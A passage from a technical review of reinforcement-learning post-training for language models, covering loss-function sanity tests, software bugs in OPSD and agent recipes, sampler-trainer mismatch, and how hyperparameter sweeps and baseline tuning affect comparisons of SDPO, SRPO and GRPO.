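A full run takes hours on several GPUs, but a programmer can catch most of these errors in seconds on a laptop by feeding the loss function a few made-up numbers and comparing the result with a calculation by hand. The following numbers are useful for a loss with clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.28.

| Toy input | Correct result | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes in a group of eight | +1.73 and −0.58 with division by the standard deviation, +0.75 and −0.25 without | Wrong advantage scaling |
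| Eight equal rewards | Eight zeros | Division by zero |
| 100 tokens with advantage +1 and 900 with −1, all ratios 1 | Loss of 0.8 with token averaging, 0 with sequence averaging | Wrong average |
| The same rollouts in two micro-batches | The same loss as before | Averaging each piece separately |
| Advantage −1, ratio 1.5 | Loss of 1.5, with a gradient | Missing minimum |
| Advantage +1, ratio 1.5 | Loss of −1.28, no gradient | Missing or symmetric clipping |
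| Tokens A, B and C from above | Forward KL 1.734, reverse KL 2.192, Jensen–Shannon 0.325 | Swapped arguments |
| Identical student and teacher | Zero loss and zero gradient | Missing tail term |
| Teacher weight 0, student weight 1, rate 0.05 | Teacher weight 0.05 after one update | Reversed moving average |
| Two successes in eight, routed by SRPO | Two GRPO rollouts with positive advantages, six SDPO rollouts | Advantages computed after routing |

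The gradient needs checking as well as the loss value, because several of the errors above leave the value correct but make the gradient wrong. In the three-token example, the gradients should match the pushes listed earlier, with opposite signs. Reverse KL also allows an independent check, because Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the full divergence equals that of a policy-gradient loss built from the log-ratios. A programmer can code both and compare their gradients on random inputs.

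Two more tests use the real model. The first gives the teacher the same weights and prompt as the student, with no privileged information. The divergence should then be zero at every position, up to rounding. If it isn't, the code is most likely comparing the student's prediction at one position with the teacher's at another, an easy mistake because the teacher's prompt is normally longer. The second test adds padding, the filler tokens that bring the rollouts in a batch to equal length, and checks that the loss stays the same.

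A short run can help show whether the programmer has chosen the divergence that the original group used, which nothing above reveals. Hübotter and colleagues plot the loss, entropy, gradient size and answer length during SDPO's coding runs, and a re-implementation in the same setting should follow those curves from the first steps. For example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 at any position, while KL has no upper limit, so a loss on the wrong scale is visible long before there are any benchmark scores.

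## Software and settings outside the formula

A loss function can pass every toy test and still train the model differently from the published method, because other programs supply the tokens, rewards and probabilities it uses. A fault in any of these inputs changes the training even though the formula stays the same. Each training step uses a prompt template, a sampling engine with a length limit, a grader and finally the trainer, which updates the weights, usually across several GPUs.

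### The OPSD bug fixes

Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced OPSD in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) and released their code on 3 March 2026. The release notes for 18 March list two fixes, each for a problem found by a different outside user. One was to the chat template, which turns a conversation into the string of tokens that the model reads. The other was to ZeRO-2, which saves memory by dividing the gradients and optimiser state among GPUs. The team reran its experiments and reported better results, with the largest improvement for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

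An earlier version of the paper stated that self-distillation needs a model of moderate capacity, but in the revised version the smallest model gains most. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 12 answers per problem. The "Best" scores use the highest-scoring checkpoint for each competition separately.

| Model | Before training | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best | GRPO, best |
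|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 64.0 |

The fixes alone do not explain the improvement, because the team also changed the loss. The March update added the cap on each vocabulary entry's contribution, and the revised paper uses forward KL. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with forward KL, but only to 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon. Running the same loss settings on both versions of the code would isolate the effect of the fixes.

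Code downloaded between 3 and 18 March has both faults, so a comparison with OPSD should state which version it used. Tests of the loss would probably have missed them. *Add OPSD example*, Zhipeng Wang's re-implementation for DeepSpeed (the library that provides ZeRO-2), includes 24 tests of masking, gradients and numerical edge cases, all of which run without a GPU. A programmer can find a distributed-training fault by training for one step on the same saved batch, first with one GPU and then with several, and comparing the resulting weights, which should agree up to rounding.

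### Options that change the method

Some options in the OPSD code have effects that their names don't suggest. The main runs use a teacher frozen at its initial weights. The code gets this teacher by disabling the LoRA weights, which leaves the original model. If a user switches off LoRA to train the whole model, the teacher changes with the student at every step. This update rule did worst in Hübotter and colleagues' comparison for SDPO. The frozen teacher is also off by default, so a user who writes a new launch script has to turn it on.

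The setting for the divergence is a trap for anyone who codes from the paper. With $p$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, Zhao and colleagues print

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert m)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert m),\qquad m=\beta q+(1-\beta)p.$$

According to the code's documentation, $\beta=0$ means forward KL, but in the printed formula it makes $m$ equal to $p$, so the loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert p)=0$ and the model learns nothing. For small $\beta$, the formula approaches $\beta$ times the forward KL, so the code presumably handles zero as a special case.

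The team's own documents describe the cap on the loss more clearly than other papers do. Zhao and colleagues' blog post specifies a cap on each vocabulary entry. According to the code's documentation, the total can become negative because the cap reduces large positive contributions but leaves negative ones unchanged. The default cap is 0.05, but the setting for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode is 0.0000001, so reproducing that run with the default would make the cap 500,000 times as high.

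The paper and its repository also give different evaluation settings for the same Qwen3-1.7B scores. The paper lists a top-p of 0.95, which means that the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, while the repository lists no top-p limit. Such differences could affect scores as much as the training does. *OPSD Experiment Results*, an outside rerun, reports an average of 57.7% for the untrained Qwen3-8B on the three competitions, while Zhao and colleagues report 61.8%. Chance in sampling would usually explain a point or two of this 4.1-point gap, which is larger than OPSD's best gain on this model (3.0 points). A reproducer should therefore measure the untrained model again instead of copying its score from the paper.

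### Prompts, length limits and graders

A chat template adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. For Qwen3 it also controls thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A model usually still answers if a marker is missing, but its answer may be worse. If training and evaluation use different templates, the final score reflects both the training and the change in prompt format.

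Self-distillation needs two prompts per question, which leaves more room for error in a re-implementation. OPSD's teacher prompt contains the reference solution, followed by an instruction for the teacher to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher writes nothing, so the instruction only makes the student's rollout a natural continuation of the prompt. In the main runs, thinking mode was off for the student during training but on for the teacher and for the evaluation. Leaving it on throughout changes the training signal. On ten problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence on mathematical tokens was 0.14 with the mixed setting and 0.09 with thinking mode on for both the student and the teacher.

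The effect of the length limit also depends on the method. OPSD stops each training rollout at 1,024 tokens, often before the model reaches an answer. This doesn't harm the loss, because OPSD needs no reward. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement. GRPO needs a final answer, so Zhao and colleagues gave it 16,000 tokens. A GRPO rollout that hits the limit normally counts as a failure, and training makes all of its tokens less likely, including any sound reasoning.

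Many libraries offer an option to leave rollouts that hit the length limit out of the loss. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on a few GPUs, describes a run that stalled because of this option. Many good rollouts in that task hit the limit, so the option removed most of the batch and left too few rollouts in each group to compare. Verma's remedy was to raise the limit. The loss curve didn't show the cause, which is a good reason to log the share of rollouts that each such option discards.

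The grader has to find the answer in the rollout before checking it. If the reference is 1/2 and the grader compares text, an answer of 0.5 is marked wrong. If every rollout answers 0.5, GRPO learns nothing from the question, even though the model can already solve it. Verma recommends putting the answer in a fixed place and comparing values instead of text. If a reward has several terms, each one needs to be checked, since Amatya and colleagues left one out of their first FactGRPO rerun. A grader can work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

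### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most post-training software runs the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts because it is fast. The trainer computes the gradients and sends the new weights to the engine after an update. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different token probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and may store them at different precision.

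In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit of about 20 can shift it by about 0.06. That changes the token's odds by about 6%. The float16 format is eight times finer in this range, but very small gradients can become zero unless the software rescales them. Engines that use 8-bit numbers for speed usually add larger errors.

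GRPO's gradient is supposed to be an average over rollouts from the model the trainer is updating. Let $\pi$ be the trainer's probabilities and $\mu$ those of the engine that generates the rollouts. The loss treats the rollouts as samples from $\pi$, so the model learns from the choices of a slightly different model, which is what "off-policy" means. Verma lost a month to this problem and describes a reward curve that deteriorates without an obvious cause.

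The ratio $w$ in GRPO's loss doesn't necessarily correct the mismatch between the trainer's token probabilities and the inference engine's. Trainers often compute the ratio's denominator themselves, so every ratio starts at 1 and the mismatch never appears in the logs. If the code takes the denominator from the engine instead, the ratio includes the mismatch, but clipping then treats the mismatch as a policy change caused by training.

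Wrong settings can do more damage than rounding. Zhao and colleagues sampled their GRPO rollouts at temperature 1.2, so the engine divided every logit by 1.2. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 0. The engine samples the less likely one with probability 0.159. If the trainer omits the division, it calculates 0.119, and the ratio of its probability to the engine's is 0.75. That is below the usual lower clipping bound of 0.8, so in a failed rollout this token would get no correction, even though the model hasn't changed yet.

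A standard remedy is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

$$c_{i,t}=\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\ C\right).$$

The weight is a constant for the optimiser. It works because, for any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}f(a)\right]=\sum_a\mu(a)\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}f(a)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)].$$

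If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.04 and the trainer gives it 0.02, the token is sampled twice as often as it would be under the trainer's probabilities, and a weight of 0.5 compensates. If the engine gives 0.01 and the trainer 0.04, the full weight is 4. A cap of $C=2$ reduces it to 2, which keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the update but leaves part of the error uncorrected. This correction is appropriate only when the trainer computed the denominator of $w$, because if the engine computed it, the extra weight corrects for the mismatch twice.

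Weights for single tokens also ignore differences in the text that came before. A weight for the whole rollout would account for them, but it multiplies thousands of ratios. With independent errors of about 0.01 in each log-probability, the errors over 10,000 tokens add up to about 1, so a typical weight would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.7. The alternative is to reduce the mismatch itself by using the same precision and sampling settings in both programs, which is usually slower. When outputs change after a speed-up, Verma first checks the KL divergence from rollouts generated in ordinary bfloat16.

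Asynchronous training can also make rollouts off-policy, because the engine keeps generating while the trainer updates and its weights may be one or more steps old. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Lambert considers a slight delay usually harmless. Lambert also lists bugs that have a similar effect on the logs or the gradient without causing a crash. One is using stored log-probabilities in place of the current ones, which keeps the ratio near 1, so clipping never applies. Others are including the prompt or padding in the loss, and attaching the reward to the last position in the array instead of the last token the model generated.

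Self-distillation over the whole vocabulary should be less sensitive to the mismatch. The trainer computes both the student's and the teacher's probabilities, so the engine only affects which texts they are compared on. The version of OPSD that scores just the sampled token is more sensitive, because its gradient is an average over the tokens the student samples. The mismatch also affects SRPO's GRPO branch.

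### Matching OpenAI's learning curves

The optimiser can differ too, even when two configuration files list the same name and values for it. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives the best-documented example. The team rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code for training GPT-2 on human preferences with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. They also ran the original code for comparison, but it worked only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so the team substituted similar texts.

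The new code came very close to the original learning curves on two tasks about writing style. To get there, the team had to match many details:

- The original sampler always wrote the full number of tokens, even after an end-of-text token. Hugging Face's library could stop there.
- The original trainer divided the logits by the sampling temperature. In an informal test without this step, the KL from the starting model rose too fast and performance got worse.
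- A response without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 got a fixed score of −1.
- TensorFlow, the original software, divided by $N$ when it calculated a variance, while PyTorch divides by $N-1$ by default.

The largest surprise was the Adam optimiser. Let $m_t$ be the running average of the gradient at step $t$ and $v_t$ the running average of its square, with decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. For a learning rate $\alpha$, both libraries subtract

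$$\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+e_t}$$

from the weights. In TensorFlow, $e_t$ is the constant $\varepsilon$ from the configuration file. In PyTorch it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the usual $\beta_2=0.999$, PyTorch's value is 32 times smaller at the first step, so early updates are larger wherever the gradients are small.

The team found this by recording the questions, responses and rewards from the original code, then training on that same data with different optimisers. The table shows the state after two passes.

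| Measurement | Original TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's rule written in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Approximate KL from the old model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |

The final results were similar with the small GPT-2 but not with GPT-2 XL, where PyTorch's version caused much larger jumps in KL. Current reproductions rarely switch between these two libraries, so this fault is mostly of historical interest, but the replay method is still useful. SDPO and OPSD have public code, so a reproducer can save a batch of rollouts and rewards from it, feed them to the new code and compare the first few updates. This rules out the sampling engine and the grader, so any difference must come from the trainer.

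Hugging Face's team did not attempt a full reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation results, because a run took almost four days and training was brittle. In the run they made, the reward rose, but the model did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences from the source, which OpenAI's model had learned to do.

### Faults between components

Newer software has more components, and Verma advises switching off optimisations one at a time when a failure is unexplained. This method revealed a conflict between GSPO and Liger, a package that combines several GPU operations to save time. Liger's combined operation did not match the way GSPO calculates its ratio, and the only symptom was mild instability. In another case, the trainer and a vision-language model handled image tokens differently, so the generated text was broken even though the loss looked plausible. A third fault occurred with ZeRO-3,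 which divides the weights themselves among GPUs. The software failed to merge the pieces correctly when it saved a checkpoint, hours into the run.

Verma recommends seven quick checks before any run with a new setup. The right-hand column gives examples of the faults they can expose.

| Check | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Print the prompt after applying the template | Missing markers, wrong thinking mode |
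| Convert one example to tokens and back | Altered special tokens |
| Inspect the loss mask | Training on the prompt, padding or tool output |
| Run the model once on labelled data | Positions shifted by one |
| Save and reload a small checkpoint | Badly merged weights |
| Copy the trainer's weights to the engine | A transfer that hangs or fails |
| Compare the engine's output before and after the copy | An engine that still uses old weights |

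### Agents and their environments

When the model is an agent that acts over many turns, the software also includes an environment, such as a terminal, a search tool or a simulated customer. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is a log of attempts to reproduce six open recipes for training such agents.

| Recipe | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Success on held-out tasks rose from 15.5% to about 51% | 138 of 2,492 task environments failed to build |
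| Echo | GRPO baseline rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; Echo's own method crashed at step 23 | A server error, and 6,170 of 8,770 training tasks unpublished |
| slime coding agent | Never trained | No training data, and no access to the required sandbox service |
| Polar | Reward went up and down until the team gave up | Stuck agents, memory growth, invalid gradients |
| tau-bench | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1% in the first few steps | About 20 minutes per step, mostly spent waiting for the simulated customer |
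| Search-R1 | Steadily rising curve | A sampling engine that ran past the end of a turn |

The Search-R1 fault shows how such errors stay hidden. The model writes a search query between two tags, receives documents and continues. The engine did not stop at the closing tag, so the model kept writing and was then trained on the extra text as if it belonged to the turn. The lists of tokens and probabilities also no longer lined up with the turns, but nothing obviously crashed. The fix was to add the closing tags for searches and answers to the engine's list of stop strings.

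Verma's rule for agents is to train only on tokens the model wrote and mask everything that came from a tool. The rule would not have caught this fault, because the model did write the extra tokens. Applying it to every loss term would also reduce Echo to plain GRPO, because it would remove the small loss that Echo deliberately adds for predicting the terminal's output. Echo and GRPO can be compared in the log only at step 14, where Echo solved 27.9% of the validation tasks and GRPO 24.2%. This is weak evidence for Echo, because there were only 60 tasks with four attempts at each.

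The Polar attempt is even harder to interpret. The team used a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the paper's 32-billion-parameter one, and 293 tasks instead of 4,500. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of the published value because of invalid gradients. The software could accept a batch once a quarter of the agents had finished, which may have favoured tasks that end quickly. Any of these changes could have caused the unstable reward, so the failure provides very little evidence about Polar's training method.

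## Designing the hyperparameter sweep

Even when the loss function and the software work, a disappointing result may mean that the method fails on this task, or only that it fails with these hyperparameters. A sweep, a set of training runs with different configurations, helps to distinguish the two. One good configuration is enough to show that a method can work, but a claim that it fails is harder to support because it covers every configuration, including those that nobody tried.

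### What failed runs rule out

Suppose a share $f$ of the configurations in the search range would work, and a researcher tries $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ fail is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If a sweep samples 12 configurations independently at random, the chance that all of them fail is 28% if one configuration in ten works and 54% if one in twenty does. This chance falls below 5% only if more than 22% of the range works, so 12 failures can't rule out a smaller working share. To rule out a working share of 5% with 95% confidence, the researcher needs 59 runs.

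In practice, researchers start from published values and adjust what looks wrong, which usually finds a working configuration sooner than choosing values at random. But extra runs can't make up for a fault they all share, such as a bug in the loss or an unsuitable length limit.

Trying every combination is rarely practical. Seven settings with two or three values each can give 288 combinations. On eight H100 GPUs, a 200-step SDPO run took Adhinarta and colleagues about 3 hours for science questions or tool use and about 40 hours for coding. At those speeds, 288 runs on one such machine would take about 36 days for science and 480 days for coding. A sweep therefore has to start with the settings that matter most.

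### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate is usually the first hyperparameter to sweep. Hübotter and colleagues tried two learning rates, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, for on-policy GRPO, which takes one optimiser step per batch of rollouts, and changed nothing else. With $10^{-5}$ for every task, Qwen3-8B reached 63.6% on Physics within five hours. When they chose the rate separately for each task, it reached 74.8%. Apart from chance, the learning rate accounts for the whole 11.2-point gain, which is larger than most gains reported for new methods. Chemistry rose from 63.4% to 71.6% in the same way, while Biology did best at the higher rate.

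Learning rates should be spaced by a roughly constant ratio, for example $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the range needs extending. Hübotter et al. and Wang et al. both chose $10^{-5}$ for SDPO on their main tasks, but this was the highest rate tested in both sweeps, so a higher rate might have done better.

The right learning rate also depends on how many optimiser steps the trainer takes per batch. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient, so a single step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The learning rate times the number of steps therefore roughly limits how far a weight can move per batch. The table gives this limit for Hübotter and colleagues' settings, all with a batch of 32 questions.

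| Configuration | Learning rate | Steps per batch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, science and tool use | $10^{-6}$ | 4 | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Single-step GRPO, science and tool use | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-5}$ |
| SDPO, science and tool use | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-5}$ |
| SDPO, coding | $10^{-6}$ | 32 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ |

The two GRPO learning rates differ by a factor of ten, but the products of learning rate and steps per batch differ only by a factor of 2.5. Someone who goes from four steps per batch to one and keeps the learning rate the same cuts the distance the policy can move on each batch to a quarter, and might wrongly conclude that a single step works badly. The learning rate and the number of steps per batch therefore need to be swept together in a small grid.

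The same arithmetic applies when comparing methods. In Adhinarta and colleagues' coding runs, the listed mini-batch sizes imply 4 optimiser steps per batch for GRPO and 32 for SDPO. Some of SDPO's faster early progress on code may come from these extra steps.

Using more questions per batch gives a less noisy gradient and usually allows a higher learning rate. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size increases, so going from 32 to 256 questions would raise the rate to about 2.8 times its original value.

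For self-distillation, the teacher's update rule is the natural next setting to sweep, because it changed SDPO's coding accuracy by more than 12 points in the ablation described earlier. The choice of divergence comes after that, and the length of the top-$K$ list can probably wait, as long as the code keeps the tail term.

### Tuning the baseline as hard as the method

Luck inflates the best score more as the number of runs grows. Suppose all configurations of a method are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two runs will then exceed the true score by about 1.1 points on average, the best of four by 2.1 and the best of eight by 2.8. Trying more configurations also makes it more likely that the sweep will include settings that actually suit the method.

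For the science and tool-use tasks, Hübotter and colleagues searched eight configurations for SDPO, four for GRPO and two for single-step GRPO. SDPO's grid was larger because it included two divergences. They chose one configuration per method for all five tasks and both base models, so noise in any one result mattered less. They also published scores from tuning each method separately for each task and model. The table shows averages over the five tasks for Qwen3-8B after five hours.

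| Method | One configuration for all tasks | Tuned for each task |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| GRPO | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| Single-step GRPO | 63.3 | 68.0 |

SDPO's lead over single-step GRPO shrinks from 8.7 points to 5.0 with separate tuning. Its lead over ordinary GRPO is small either way.

When one method has had more runs than another, a researcher can still compare them at an equal budget. Sort the $n$ scores of the larger sweep from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(n)}$. The expected best score from $k$ randomly chosen runs is

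$$\mathbb E[\text{best of }k]=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$-th lowest score is the best of the $k$. If eight runs scored 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70 and 73, the best of all eight is 73, but the expected best of four is 70.9, which is fairer to compare with a baseline that had four runs. This calculation requires a score for every run, which is a good reason to publish them all.

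Copying a baseline's published settings saves runs but can leave the baseline badly tuned for the new experiment. Li and colleagues trained for ten hours using GRPO and SDPO settings that Hübotter and colleagues had chosen for five-hour runs. They set SRPO's learning rate to $5\times10^{-6}$, roughly halfway between the two baselines' rates, and report no sweep. SRPO therefore had no obvious tuning advantage, but its learning rate was half of SDPO's. SDPO collapsed late in these runs, and a lower learning rate often delays collapse. Training SDPO at $5\times10^{-6}$ would show how much of SRPO's stability comes from its routing of rollouts.

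### Training length

Short pilot runs save money, but they can lead to choosing the wrong configuration. After one hour, Hübotter and colleagues' single-step GRPO averaged 62.2% with Qwen3-8B, ahead of ordinary GRPO at 60.8%. After five hours, it averaged 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO had reached 70.4%. Its best score on each of the four science subjects had risen by at most 0.2 points since the first hour.

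Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared two ways of combining GRPO with SDPO. Mixing the two methods' advantages for every rollout beat SRPO's routing (without its certainty weights) by 0.7 points after one hour, but trailed it by 3.3 points after ten. Pilot runs are useful for discarding configurations that diverge at once, but much less reliable for ranking those that are still improving.

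Whether SDPO or GRPO scores higher can also depend on training length. Adhinarta and colleagues trained both on coding problems for 200 steps, rather than the original comparison's 80. On the problems used in training, SDPO led at step 80, but with the Qwen3 models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. At step 200, Qwen3-8B scored 46.2% with GRPO and 44.0% with SDPO on held-out test cases for those problems.

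Comparisons also need a clear unit of run length. In Li and colleagues' ten-hour runs, a step took 91.5 seconds on average with GRPO and 83.7 with SDPO, largely because GRPO's answers were longer. Ten hours therefore allowed about 390 GRPO steps and 430 SDPO steps. Hours are a fair unit for comparing compute use, but a group with different GPUs cannot reproduce a stopping point given only in hours.

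### The STEPS sweep of SDPO and SRPO

Wang and colleagues' re-implementation of SDPO and SRPO shows how hard it is to interpret a failure after a partial sweep. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for up to 300 steps, with 32 questions per batch and eight rollouts per question in the main runs. The table lists the seven settings they varied, with the values they used for their main results and those published for the original science and tool-use experiments.

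| Setting | Values tested | Main SDPO run | Main SRPO run | Published SDPO | Published SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Questions per batch | 32, 256 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Teacher's moving-average rate | 0, 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top-$K$ list | 20, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
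| Divergence | Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon |
| Thinking mode | On for both roles, or for the teacher only | On for both | On for both | Off | Off |
| Cap per vocabulary entry | 0, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None listed | None listed |

The full grid has $3\times2\times2\times2\times3\times2\times2=288$ combinations for each method. Wang and colleagues report more than 12 configurations over two model sizes. They say the baselines use the best setting from a grid over learning rate and batch size. That grid has six combinations, so covering it for both methods at one model size would take 12 runs. If the total was close to 12, few runs were left for the other five settings.

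During training with SDPO and SRPO, answers became shorter, entropy rose, and validation accuracy fell 18 to 19 points from an early peak. The shorter answers and higher entropy appeared across the sweep within 150 to 200 steps. GRPO remained stable on the same data with the same optimiser.

The final results come from the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, which were step 35 for SDPO, step 65 for SRPO and step 250 for GRPO. By step 35, SDPO had trained on only 1,120 questions. The table gives these checkpoints' accuracy in percent, and the average covers all five benchmarks.

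| Qwen3-8B | Average | 95% interval | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.95 | 75.0–82.9 | 67.50 | 58.27 |
| GRPO | 78.75 | 74.7–82.8 | 68.96 | 53.85 |
| SDPO | 64.04 | 59.6–68.5 | 41.25 | 39.90 |
| SRPO | 70.05 | 65.9–74.2 | 54.17 | 37.31 |

The intervals leave out the variation between training runs. Even so, SDPO and SRPO clearly damaged these particular models. The comparison is less useful for judging how much the two methods could improve a model, because GRPO did not improve the average either and the untrained model already scored about 96% on two of the five benchmarks.

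It is also unclear whether GRPO was well tuned. Wang and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with one optimiser step per batch. Adhinarta and colleagues found GRPO unstable at that rate on science and tool use, and lowered the rate to $10^{-6}$. The mathematics run did not collapse, but a lower rate might have given a stronger baseline.

The learning rates in the sweep were reasonable. SDPO's main rate matches the published one for science and tool use, although the original coding runs used a tenth of it. SRPO's main rate is twice the published one, but the sweep also included the published value. The grid includes both methods' published settings except for thinking mode, which was off for both student and teacher in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues do not list the individual runs, so readers cannot tell whether they tried the other published values together.

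Scores for each run would also show whether any configuration beats the untrained model's 78.95%, which is the comparison that matters. A small enough learning rate must avoid most of the damage, because the model stays at its untrained score as the rate approaches zero. If accuracy at $10^{-6}$ was still well below 78.95%, the case against SDPO in this setting would be much stronger than if the drop had almost vanished.

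Only thinking mode has detailed results. With thinking off for the student during training, SDPO averaged 62.59% and SRPO 69.22%, slightly below the main runs. Evaluating the same models without thinking mode and with a shorter answer limit left more room for improvement. The untrained model scored 49.34% and GRPO scored 58.73%, but SDPO and SRPO fell below the untrained model, to 38.75% and 30.66%. These results make it unlikely that the failure was due to a mismatch in thinking mode or a lack of room to improve.

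Wang and colleagues kept some potentially important settings fixed. They sampled rollouts at temperature 0.6, while the original SDPO and SRPO experiments used 1.0. A lower temperature makes the rollouts for a question more alike, which affects both GRPO's comparisons and the solutions available to the teacher. The answer limit was 32,768 tokens, four times the limit in the original experiments.

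The weight on distillation also stayed constant, and another of the team's experiments suggests that this matters. On Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO averaged 57.73% and SDPO 38.83%. A variant of STEPS that applied distillation to every token, but phased it out by step 40 and continued with GRPO, averaged 56.68%. Its teacher was also given only a short label for the type of error or reasoning step, so the earlier end to distillation may not explain all of the difference from SDPO. Still, the duration of distillation is a strong candidate for a further sweep.

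Self-distillation does not always damage this model on this kind of data. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with OPSD on mathematics problems from the same OpenThoughts collection. Its average score on three competitions rose from 63.1% before training to 65.0% at the best checkpoint. That run used LoRA, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens and a gradient limit one-tenth of Wang and colleagues'. OPSD is a different method, but these settings would be worth trying with SDPO.

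Wang and colleagues' sweep is good evidence that SDPO and SRPO can fail badly on long mathematical reasoning, and that several plausible changes don't prevent this. It is weaker evidence that the objectives themselves are unsuitable. The most informative next runs would use the published values together, then lower only the learning rate, then phase out distillation early.

### Four comparisons of SDPO and GRPO

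Tuning and training length also help explain why papers disagree about SDPO on its original science and tool-use tasks. Three of the four papers below appeared earlier. The fourth, *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), proposes using self-distillation only when every rollout for a question fails, and includes ordinary SDPO as a baseline. It covers only the four science subjects, so the last column gives SDPO's lead on those subjects for every paper. The other results are for Qwen3-8B, and the leads are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

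| Paper | Training length | Score reported | SDPO | GRPO | SDPO's lead | Lead on science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 5 hours | Best so far | 72.0 | 70.4 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 hour | Best so far | 64.8 | 61.8 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 hours | Best so far | 71.1 | 72.5 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 hours | Best so far | 71.1 | 74.0 | −2.9 | −2.8 |
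| Adhinarta and colleagues | 200 steps | Final | 66.1 | 67.0 | −0.9 | +2.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 passes over the data | After training | 65.74 (science) | 56.67 (science) | No tool-use result | +9.1 |

The first three papers report nearly identical five-task averages for the untrained model: 49.5%, 49.5% and 49.6%. Differences in evaluation are therefore unlikely to explain why their results for the trained models differ.

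The effect of training length is clearest because Li and colleagues' three rows come from the same runs. SDPO learned faster and led after one hour, then stopped improving while GRPO continued to improve. The large lead for SDPO that Zhang and colleagues report may be partly due to stopping training early. With the other papers' data split and 32 questions per batch, two passes through the data would take only 28 steps for Biology and 118 for Chemistry.

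Their GRPO baseline also looks weak. It averaged 56.67% on the science subjects, while Li and colleagues' GRPO reached 61.2% after one hour. Their SDPO teacher receives the correct solution to every question, even when no rollout succeeds, so it has more information than the original teacher did.

Baseline tuning could have reversed Adhinarta and colleagues' result. Their GRPO, which used one optimiser step per batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, averaged 67.0%, against 66.1% for SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues' single-step GRPO at $10^{-5}$ averaged 63.3%, and SDPO would have beaten that baseline. When Hübotter and colleagues tuned single-step GRPO for each task, its scores on Chemistry, Physics, Materials and tool use were within 3 points of Adhinarta and colleagues' results, so the two groups' GRPO runs agree fairly well once the learning rates match.

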